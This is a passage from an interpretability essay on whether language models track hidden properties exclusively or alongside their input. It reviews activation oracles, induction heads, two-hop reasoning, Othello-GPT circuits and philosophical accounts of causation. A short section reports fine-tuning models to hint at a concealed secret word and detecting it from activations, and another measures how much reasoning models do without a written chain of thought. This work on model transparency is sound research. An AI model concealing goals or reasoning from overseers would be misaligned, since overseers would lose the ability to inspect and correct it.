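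| What the answering model received | Average accuracy, Llama 3 | Average accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of every token (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations of one token (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline matched or beat both methods on average, even though Patchscopes produced one answer for each layer of the verbaliser and got credit if any of them was right.

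The baseline shows that the questions can be answered without the target's activations, but it doesn't show that the verbalisers work by recovering the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues therefore trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama 3 answer the questions from the reconstruction. With activations from every token, this method's accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of question, the same as LIT's. With activations from one token, it averaged about 0.31 using the better of two reconstruction models, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. Recovering the text is therefore enough to explain LIT's average score and much of Patchscopes' score, but not the results on every kind of question. On questions about athletes' sports, for instance, accuracy was 0.76 with the reconstructed text and 0.84 with LIT.

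To separate the two models' knowledge, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained the target on fictional biographies that the verbaliser had never seen, and confirmed that the target had learned them. When both the people and their attributes were made up, Patchscopes and LIT scored zero on every question. The researchers then reversed the arrangement, so that the verbaliser knew the biographies and the target didn't. The methods then answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the question.

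These are findings about the verbalisers and the tests used to evaluate them. A correct description is weak evidence that the target represents a hidden property if the verbaliser could have worked the property out from the text, though the target may still represent it. The target had learned the facts about the invented people, but the verbalisers failed to report them, so a failed description is not evidence that the target lacks the property. The experiment does show that the target's activations at the tested layer carried the input well enough for another model to reconstruct it.

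The same problem affects activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. Much of their training consists of naming the words near a given position. *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which the target read either a complete maths problem or one missing necessary information. The researchers gave the oracle activations from identical text that followed both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. They call the suspected cause text inversion, meaning that the oracle paraphrases nearby text. However, the test doesn't establish that the target represented the missing information at those particular words, so the oracle may not be responsible for all of the failure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues,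 2026) also names text inversion as a reason these tools are hard to evaluate.

Text inversion can't explain every success. *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles can recover information that fine-tuning put into a model and that appears nowhere in its input. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest example in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned copies of four language models to hint at a secret word without saying it, with separate copies for "moon", "ship" and "snow". They then gave the copies identical prompts and applied verbalisers trained only on the original models. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

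Identical text therefore led to different descriptions, which an inverter could not produce. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, which was applied assuming fixed weights, because the weights here differ between copies. The activations can carry a secret word that the prompt gives no information about. They presumably carry the prompt as well, so the result supports the inclusive claim but neither supports nor weakens the exclusive one.

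### Where the input fades

Particular places in the network can still lose information about the input. Language models often receive words in meaningless pieces. Llama-2-7b, for example, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and has to combine these into a representation of the whole word. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on each layer of this model and of Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours.

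At most positions, the probes' accuracy at recovering this information fell gradually, if at all. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, it fell abruptly in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon had trouble identifying either "Star" or "Wars" from the state. Having seen too few names in training doesn't seem to explain this, because the probes failed less at the first and middle tokens of names, and names and other sequences were about equally rare in their training data.

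Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole. Of the findings here, this comes closest to a hidden property replacing the surface input. But they used probes to measure the loss of the pieces and did not test whether a representation of the whole replaced them. The result is also compatible with injectivity, because a more powerful probe can succeed where a linear one fails. The loss is local, too, since "Star" remains readable at its own position and later positions can retrieve it from there through attention.

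A single state can also hold a word's surface form and its meaning in different subspaces (sets of directions within the activations). Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found these subspaces in Llama-2-7b using two groups of attention heads, one that copies word meanings and one that copies literal tokens. After they passed the states through the weights of the meaning-copying heads, arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing gave the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unprocessed states. The token-copying heads supported arithmetic on word forms, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Filtering out some of the surface information evidently makes the meaning easier to read, but the meaning subspace may still contain some surface information.

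*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces without choosing concepts in advance. One 64-dimensional subspace holds the previous token while "almost excluding the current token", so part of a state can discard information that the whole state retains. Another subspace indicates that a token is a repeat if the token is fairly uncommon, and otherwise encodes the token itself, so an exclusion that holds on one set of texts may fail on another.

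### At what level could the exclusive claim be true?

For Othello-GPT, the claim that an internal state carries the board and nothing else about the moves could refer to the whole state, the "mine" and "yours" directions within it, or the labels a probe produces.

The exclusion assumption is almost certainly false for the complete state. If Othello-GPT meets the conditions of the theorem, two different games that reach the same board leave it in different states. The network is like the state in the parity example that stores the three bits along with their parity, although its input may be much harder to decode.

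The claim is trivially true of the labels, since a probe that always names the right disc gives the same labels for any two games that reach the same board. But the exact values along the probe's directions could still differ between two such games. One could test this by holding the board fixed and trying to recover the moves from those values alone. A failure would be good evidence that this part of the state did not carry the moves, at least in any form that the chosen decoder could read.

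Even that would not establish the exclusive claim about tracking, because the remaining activations could still carry information about the moves to the output. Recovering the moves from the complete state does not refute the claim either, because the network may not use them.

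## Do models use the hidden property and the input side by side?

Researchers have found that some models reach the same answer by two causal paths from the input, an indirect route through the hidden property and a direct route that bypasses it. Showing this requires experiments that interfere with one route and leave the other intact.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas. The model could work out the state and then look up its capital, or it could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin from texts that mention both. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which it does in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one particular prompt and the model's next token.

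*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a "replacement model", a version of a language model whose steps are easier to follow. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately. This second network has many features (30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku), of which only a small number are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, and researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them. The replacement model uses these features in place of the MLP layers.

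Each active feature is a node in the graph. The arrow from a feature *s* to a later feature *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) · *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*(*s*) is the activity of the first feature and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so one can read off how much each earlier feature contributed. The full graph can have millions of arrows. The researchers remove the nodes that matter least and group the remaining features by meaning.

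In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for "capital", activate features that promote the answer "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs two-step reasoning and also uses a shortcut.

They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt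 still contained "Dallas", so the answer must have depended on the internal representation of the state.

The swap is good evidence for the indirect route, but it reveals little about the strength of the direct one. A direct route should have kept favoring "Austin", yet the model's answer changed. However, the researchers suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which does more than switch them off, and they choose how strongly to activate the replacements. Under these conditions, the intervention could override a direct route that contributes a good deal to the ordinary answer. The evidence for the direct route comes mainly from the graph, so the claim that the two routes coexist depends more on the graph's accuracy than the claim of two-step reasoning does.

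There are several reasons to be cautious about the graph. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original for only half the prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers add error terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that the two models could still reach the same output by different mechanisms. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why information moved from one position to another. Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they expect even those graphs to capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The shortcut could therefore be stronger or weaker than it looks, and the graph could miss other routes.

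### Two ways to copy a word

Copying text is a cleaner case because researchers can disable each route separately. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", which the model receives as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" has just appeared again. An attention head called a token induction head can find the earlier "w" and make the model more likely to output the token that followed it, "ax". This works for any sequence of tokens, including nonsense. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of head, the concept induction head, which copies whole words by their meaning. Here the meaning is the hidden property and the tokens are the surface input.

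To find these heads, they built prompts from a string of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens. The string then appeared again, followed by only the first token of the name. They also made corrupted prompts by replacing everything in the first half with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the intact prompt, just before the name began for the second time, and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt. The head's concept-copying score is the average, over 1,024 names, of

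*P*(*c*₂ | corrupted prompt with the head's output inserted) − *P*(*c*₂ | corrupted prompt),

where *c*₂ is the *second* token of the name. A head that copies one token at a time would have no reason to raise the probability of the token after next, so a high score suggests that the head carries the whole name. For the token-copying score, they replaced the names with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next one.

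In all four models tested, the two rankings had little overlap at the top. Token heads attended to the token they were about to copy, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word. A few heads did some of both.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-ranked heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with the average over unrelated text. The model had to complete a list of words that corresponded to an earlier list, for example by translating each word into English. The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows.

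| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The first two rows show that each set of heads does something the other can't do well. The model can copy an English word such as "waxwing" either token by token or as a unit of meaning. Someone who disabled only the concept heads and tested only English copying would therefore conclude that those heads play no part in it, and disabling only the token heads would lead to the same conclusion about them. The two conclusions can't both be right unless some third mechanism does the copying.

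The ability to copy after damage doesn't prove that both routes were active beforehand, because one could be a backup that takes over when the other fails. Evidence from copying whole sentences makes this less likely. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b no longer copied a sentence exactly but paraphrased it, turning "comments to his lines" into "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a Python loop, wrote more compact code with the same purpose. The concept heads evidently supply the meaning but not the exact wording, so the intact model must have been using its token heads. The concept heads' scores also come from their outputs in an undamaged model. These results make a good case that models use both routes during ordinary copying.

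The separation isn't perfect. Disabling the concept heads did less damage to the translation of single-token words, so token heads may help with meaning for those words. The effects of disabling token heads were also less clear in Pythia-6.9b than in the other three models.

### Questions without a shortcut

The models in these examples had a direct route. To test whether a model can answer without one, researchers need questions that it can't answer from a learned association. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It is meant to work out the year first, but many texts mention Johansson and the United States together, so a correct answer doesn't show that it did.

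SOCRATES, a 2024 dataset of 7,232 cases, excludes questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training, as well as questions that a model could answer by guessing. About 85% of the queries in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts. Among SOCRATES questions for which the model knew both separate facts, the best models succeeded on about 80% when the missing middle step was a country but only about 5% when it was a year.

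The 80% figure is strong evidence for an indirect route through countries. The 5% figure suggests that when models do answer questions like the one about Johansson, they usually reach the answer some other way. But neither figure shows what a model does when both routes are available, because the dataset leaves out those questions.

Checking everything a model has read is also very hard. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing facts. They fine-tuned four language models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data included the combined question for 450 of the 693 such chains, to teach the models how to combine facts, and the other 243 served as the test.

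The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step (chain of thought). When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. One possible reason is that a model processes its layers in order, so once it has found the spouse's name, it can't look up a birthplace stored in an earlier layer. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the first fact into early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into later ones. Neither this nor rewarding the model for representing the spouse internally helped.

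The models did succeed when only one of the facts was invented. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, they could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No earlier text could have linked this Kevin to Python's creator, so a memorised association can't explain the answer. This is about the clearest evidence that an indirect route can work on its own. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models combine facts reliably when the second step resembles what they saw in training, and fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts. This may explain the contrast with Russ and Hay, since naming Python's creator is an ordinary second step and naming an invented person's birthplace is not.

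A model that answers correctly may not take the steps in the expected order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer to a multi-step question can become readable at an earlier layer than the intermediate answer. We would expect the reverse if the model derived the final answer only from the intermediate one. The model may have reached the final answer directly from the question, but the finding doesn't rule out that the method of reading the layers missed an early, weak representation of the intermediate answer.

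How well models do without writing out steps varies greatly between models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models that read about people's birth years and must go through one person to find another's birth year. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt. The same models were almost perfect when the question needed only one step.

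The strongest commercial models do much better than this. On two-step questions written to make memorised answers unlikely, GPT-4 got about 10% right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% when filler text after the question gave it more room to compute. One three-step test question asks the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, answered correctly in all 20 attempts, compared with 30% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answer to such an odd question, although it may not have taken every step separately.

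Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in 50% of attempts without writing out any reasoning. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra on the same tasks and estimates a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. The earlier median prediction was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but the improvement was especially clear on tasks that require sequential steps, including chains of look-ups.

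Current models can therefore take indirect routes that earlier ones couldn't. That makes the inclusive claim more plausible for a wider range of hidden properties, but models may still use shortcuts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku could work out Austin by way of Texas but apparently still used a shortcut.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

The experiments on the network that Li and colleagues trained to predict Othello moves show that it uses an internal board, but not how it computes that board from the moves or the next move from the board. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network relies on many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then updates the internal board along that row. The neuron doesn't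 apply the same rule elsewhere. Lin and colleagues couldn't exclude a single general algorithm running alongside these rules, but they thought the network probably used only the rules.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for such rules systematically by fitting small decision trees that predict each neuron's activity from the board. Simple rules accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one middle layer. Some of these neurons detect that a move along a particular diagonal has become legal. Disabling the neurons for one such pattern harmed predictions involving that pattern about five to ten times as much as predictions involving other patterns.

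I think it would mostly be a mistake to treat this collection of rules as the direct route and conclude that Othello-GPT uses both routes.

Brittle heuristics count against the exclusive claim only if some of them bypass the board. A rule that works out a change of colours from the latest move and a few occupied squares helps the network compute the board, and a rule that detects a legal diagonal from the colours of the discs helps it use the board, so both belong to the indirect route. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* likewise describes the network as first updating its board and then predicting legal moves from it.

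Lin and colleagues found one possible bypass. Some neurons become active at a particular stage of the game, whatever the moves have been, and may favour moves that are common at that stage. The number of moves so far is a surface fact, which the network can get from the length of the move list. But every move adds exactly one disc, so the board also determines the number of moves. Ordinary games therefore can't show whether these neurons depend on the length of the list or on the board.

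### Same position, different histories

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison that is missing from the Othello edits. Its compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that end in the same state. A companion test checks whether the model distinguishes sequences that end in different states.

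One set of models was trained on New York taxi journeys, written as lists of turns. The models almost always predicted a legal next turn, and a probe could usually recover the taxi's location from their activations. Yet models trained on efficient journeys mostly failed the compression test. These models often accepted a continuation after one journey but rejected it after another that had reached the same intersection with the same destination. The street map reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets that don't exist and couldn't physically fit. The models also made many more errors when forced to take detours.

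The exclusive claim is false for these models because something about the journey other than the taxi's current location and destination affects the output. But this result doesn't establish that the models use both routes, because the probe shows only that they encode the location, not that they use it.

In Othello, by contrast, a network trained on random legal games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. The first network's success is the best behavioural evidence for the exclusive claim in these experiments. But the tests only check whether a continuation counts as acceptable, so they would miss shifts in probability too small to change that.

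The difference between the two networks may partly come from their training games. In random games, the board and the player to move determine everything that one can predict about the next move. In championship games, earlier moves may also reveal something about the players' skill or style, so using them could improve predictions. This wouldn't explain mistakes about which moves are legal, but it suggests that exclusivity is more likely when the hidden property makes the rest of the input useless for prediction.

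In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on small new tasks and examined how they generalised. When an Othello model predicted the wrong board, the predicted board often had the same legal next moves as the true one. The model may therefore group positions by their legal moves more readily than by their discs. This result concerns how a model learns a new task and doesn't identify the routes it used for the old one. But it suggests that the hidden property a model relies on may be coarser than the one researchers have in mind.

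### One network, several sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of two Othello-like games. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs instead of the whole line. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both NoMidFlip and ordinary Othello but lead to different boards. To predict well, a network must take both boards into account until a move rules out one of the games.

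The networks didn't build a separate board for each game. When the researchers edited the internal board with a probe trained on one game, the edit worked nearly as well for the other. In another mixture, both games had the same rules, but one used a scrambled vocabulary in which each token stood for a different square. The probe directions for these two games looked unrelated, but after a single rotation their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. Rotating the activations from an ordinary game gave nearly perfect predictions in the scrambled vocabulary.

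This is good evidence that the board representation has a structure that doesn't depend on particular tokens, but not that the network has discarded the tokens. The need for a rotation shows that the activations still reflect which vocabulary the input used, and the network needs that information to answer in the same vocabulary.

For ordinary Othello mixed with NoMidFlip, Chawla and colleagues also traced how the network handles conflicts between the two games. An MLP in the fourth layer picks out squares whose contents would differ between the games. One attention head in the fifth layer passes this information on, and the rest of the network uses it to favour one set of rules. The researchers tested this circuit on games that were still ambiguous. They considered only moves legal in one game but not the other, and measured the share of probability that went to ordinary Othello's moves.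 Steering the circuit one way raised this share from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering it the other way lowered it to 0.01. Steering the next most important head in the same layer had no effect.

The shared board and the circuit that chooses between rules both clearly affect the output, so an explanation that named only the board would be incomplete. But the circuit computes the conflict from the shared board representation, so it isn't a direct route from the moves to the output. It adds another hidden property, which game is being played. The experiment can't show whether the moves also affect the output in some way that bypasses both the board and the circuit.

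The second cause would have been easy to miss. Disabling the circuit reduced the probability on legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964. It raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115, but these moves are so rare that they hardly affect an average over ordinary games.

Networks don't always represent both possible boards accurately. In a third variant, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and so many games are possible that training almost never includes a sequence of more than about twelve moves that is legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello. On such sequences, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate at the fifth layer, while a probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, so the network had largely settled on ordinary Othello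 early on. The same architecture kept both boards accurate only when training made both useful.

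## Why do explanations of model behaviour tend to name a single cause?

A researcher who found the shared board in the MetaOthello networks and then stopped would have missed the circuit that chooses between the two sets of rules. The mistake would have been to presume that, because they had correctly identified one internal cause, no other was at work. This unique-cause presumption turns the inclusive claim into the exclusive one without further evidence.

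People rarely state the exclusion assumption openly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe a closely related assumption, that every phenomenon has a single explanation. They think it is implicit in much interpretability research. To explain its appeal, they cite psychological work showing that people like accounts that fit everything into one story and want a definite conclusion. There are also legitimate arguments for naming one cause.

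### Explanatory exclusion

In *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989), the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. Kim was mainly concerned with human action. If the firing of neurons completely explains why someone's arm went up, it is unclear what the person's wish to vote could still explain. Either the two explanations are connected, or at least one is incomplete, or one must be rejected.

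This reasoning doesn't apply to Othello-GPT, because the moves and the internal board aren't independent. The moves cause the state that carries the board, so both can explain the predictions, just as a struck match and the spark it produces can both explain a fire. Neither explanation is complete, since the board alone doesn't explain how the network arrived at it and the moves alone leave out the steps in between.

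A direct route that bypasses the board is a harder case, because it would run alongside the indirect one. If the board completely explained a prediction, Kim's principle would leave no room for a second, independent explanation. But the probes and edits show only that the board makes a difference, which would also be true if it were part of the explanation. Showing that the explanation is complete would require showing that no other route contributes. The principle can't be used to establish this exclusive claim, because it applies only if the explanation is already known to be complete.

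Two sufficient causes of the same event are much less of a coincidence when they have a common origin. Two routes through a network start from the same input, and training adjusts both towards the same answer. People who doubt that events often have two sufficient causes tend to regard such cases as coincidences, so their doubt has less force here. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that redundancy is common in trained networks, since researchers can remove many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of performance. This is a reason not to start by presuming that a behaviour has only one sufficient cause, though it doesn't show that any particular behaviour has two.

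### Parsimony and proportion

One defence of naming a single cause is that we shouldn't add causes without need. Let *E* be the finding that editing Othello-GPT's internal board changes its predictions to match. By Bayes' rule,

P(both | *E*) / P(board only | *E*) = [P(*E* | both) / P(*E* | board only)] × [P(both) / P(board only)],

where "both" means that the network also uses a direct route. Because the repeated overwriting would have suppressed a direct route anyway, the first ratio on the right is probably not far below 1. The answer then depends mostly on the last ratio, which is how plausible the two hypotheses were before anyone ran the experiment.

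I doubt that parsimony makes that ratio small in a transformer, even though "both" has one more cause than "board only". Each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it, so information about the input can bypass any computation without a special mechanism. "Board only" has fewer causes, but it requires the strong assumption that none of these other paths makes any difference.

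Sceptics can appeal to parsimony too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes and rejects the view that language models are most simply explained as matching surface statistics and understanding nothing. The preference for one cause can therefore favour either the hidden property or the surface input, depending on which one a person starts with.

Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) offers a better defence. Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Scarlet was enough to make it peck, but crimson would have worked as well, so Yablo takes the triangle's redness to be the cause. On this view, the best cause is proportionate to its effect, meaning that it includes only what mattered.

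Huge numbers of move sequences lead to the same Othello board. If the network would have made the same predictions after any of them, an explanation should name the board, and there is no point in listing the moves. In the same way, it should name red rather than scarlet when any shade of red would have had the same effect.

However, the exclusive claim is itself the condition that different sequences with the same board lead to the same predictions. We can use proportionality to decide which cause to name if the condition holds, but not to establish that it holds. The condition seems to fail for the Othello network trained on championship games, which often treated games differently even when they had reached the same board. A proportionate cause of that network's predictions would have to include something about the history of the game.

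The right level of detail also depends on the effect. Two boards can differ in a disc that has no bearing on the next move, so the board is too specific to explain which moves the network treats as legal, and the proportionate cause is coarser. The board may not be specific enough, though, to explain the exact probability of each move. Yablo's idea is a good guide to which cause to mention for a given purpose, but it doesn't imply that the causes we leave out have no influence. In fact, Yablo argued that red and scarlet do not compete for influence.

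### When either of two components is enough

Experiments can favour a single cause, or miss causes altogether, even if the researcher has no such preference. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and it breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock counts as a cause of the bottle breaking.

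Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each sufficient to produce it. Researchers who disable a network's components one at a time can miss such causes, because they count a component as a cause only if the behaviour changes without it. Suppose components A and B each add 6 to the score of the right answer, everything else contributes −3, and the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)). Disabling either A or B alone lowers that probability from 99.99% to about 95%, but disabling both lowers it to about 5%.

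| Components left in place | Score | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 0.9999 |
| Only one of them | 3 | 0.953 |
| Neither | −3 | 0.047 |

Removing component A or B alone lowers the network's success rate by less than five percentage points, while removing both lowers it by 95. A researcher who keeps only the components that lower it by at least ten points when removed alone would discard both A and B, leaving nearly all of the network's success unexplained.

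In this example, the researcher could find both components from the scores, because removing either one lowers the score by 6 whether or not the other is present. But the same levelling-off can happen inside a network. If a later component responds no more strongly to A and B together than to either alone, removing just one of them will not change the final output, however it is measured. Mueller expects that contributions usually add up, so that each component has a measurable effect, and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

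The evidence is better for a related pattern called preemption. If Suzy's rock hits the bottle first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was, Billy's throw did not break it, although it would have if Suzy had missed. Mueller gives two examples from language models. Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads, which take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally perform it. McGrath and colleagues found that later parts of a model can compensate when researchers disable an earlier one, which they called the Hydra effect.

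Mueller says that simple removal will find the main cause in such cases and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates partially, but if it compensates fully, removing the main component doesn't change the model's behaviour either, so the method misses both.

The exclusive claim can be true of the model's ordinary behaviour if a direct route from the input is only a backup, even though the model could produce the same behaviour without the hidden property. If the direct route and the route through the hidden property are both active, the claim is false, even though disabling the direct route may not change the behaviour. Tracking also requires behaviour to depend on a state. If this meant that changing that state alone must change the behaviour, a model with two sufficient routes would track neither the hidden property nor the input. Dependence must therefore include cases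 where changing the state affects behaviour only when the other route is disabled.

Mueller suggests injecting a component's activity into runs where it is normally inactive, as well as removing it from runs where it is active. In the example above, adding A to a run with neither component raises the probability from 0.047 to 0.953, so A's effect becomes visible. The Othello edits are closer to injection than to removal. They show that an altered board is enough to change the predictions, but they don't rule out other causes, just as knowing that Suzy's rock was enough to break the bottle doesn't tell us whether Billy also threw one.

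Removing components in groups would also help, but there are too many groups to test them all. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads make 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ possible sets. Mueller therefore recommends searches that build up a set step by step, and also recommends more varied test data. For example, one neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political ones, and both might make country names more likely. The two could look interchangeable on a narrow range of questions, and only a wider range would distinguish them.

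### Who has the burden of proof?

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, proposes reversing the unique-cause presumption, so that a putative cause counts as a real one unless there is independent evidence that something blocked it. Something is a putative cause if changing it would have changed the outcome had some of the acknowledged causes been different. Billy's throw qualifies because it would have determined whether the bottle broke if Suzy hadn't thrown. But there is independent evidence that his throw was blocked, since his rock never hit the bottle.

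In another of Dyrkolbotn's examples, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. Julie's dose was enough by itself, but nothing suggests that it stopped Jane's from working, so Dyrkolbotn counts both doses as causes. This is controversial, and under a well-known formal theory by Joseph Halpern, Jane's dose is not a cause.

The rule works well for neural networks because researchers can often get the evidence it requires. They can measure what a suspected backup component contributes while the rest of the network is intact, which is the equivalent of checking whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. If the component contributes nothing towards the answer until the main component is removed, it was only a backup. If it contributes all along, we should count it as a cause unless we find that something later cancels its contribution. The rule doesn't require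 us to count every neuron as a cause, since it applies only to components that would matter if others were removed.

### What circuits and labels leave out

Many explanations of model behaviour identify a circuit, a small part of the network that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Mueller discusses an example that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The model continues numbered lists, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Two mechanisms produce what looks like a single behaviour. The first promotes the next item in an ordered series, and the second copies elements of earlier lists in the same text.

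The original circuit also contained a "succession" feature with nothing leading into it, because the method looked for effects on the final prediction and not for what activated each feature. Mueller ran the method again to find what activated the succession feature. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Another path started from commas and led to commas inside lists of numbers. The succession feature turned out to respond mainly to numbers, not to ordered series in general.

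In the original circuit, the model seems to start from an abstract idea of "next". The new circuit includes the surface input that this idea depends on. The difference shows that a method can leave an input out of an explanation even when no one has found that the input has no influence. The new circuit isn't evidence against the exclusive claim, because the input's influence is still indirect.

Labels can have a similar effect, because they usually reflect only a feature's strongest responses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* discusses the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It reaches its highest activity only when the input concerns the bridge, whether in English, other languages or pictures. Labels such as "bridge" or "famous landmark" are therefore too broad for its strongest responses, but the feature may still respond weakly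 to similar bridges or other sights in San Francisco. If these weak responses also affect the output, the label describes only part of what the feature does.

Single neurons are worse in this respect, because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Even a well-chosen set of directions can have this problem. For example, the subspace described earlier flags repeats of uncommon tokens but otherwise encodes the token itself. Labelling it "repetition" would name a hidden property but leave out the surface input that the subspace also encodes.

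### Several explanations that pass the same test

If only one explanation could pass the usual tests, passing them would be good evidence that no other explanation is needed. Méloux and colleagues checked whether only one could pass, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

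They began with a method that finds a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found about 536 such readings per circuit on average.

Méloux and colleagues also tried a method that starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". To test whether some neurons represent an intermediate step, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy those neurons' activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux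 and colleagues tested two algorithms and found perfect accuracy for both, with 159 different ways of matching their steps to neurons.

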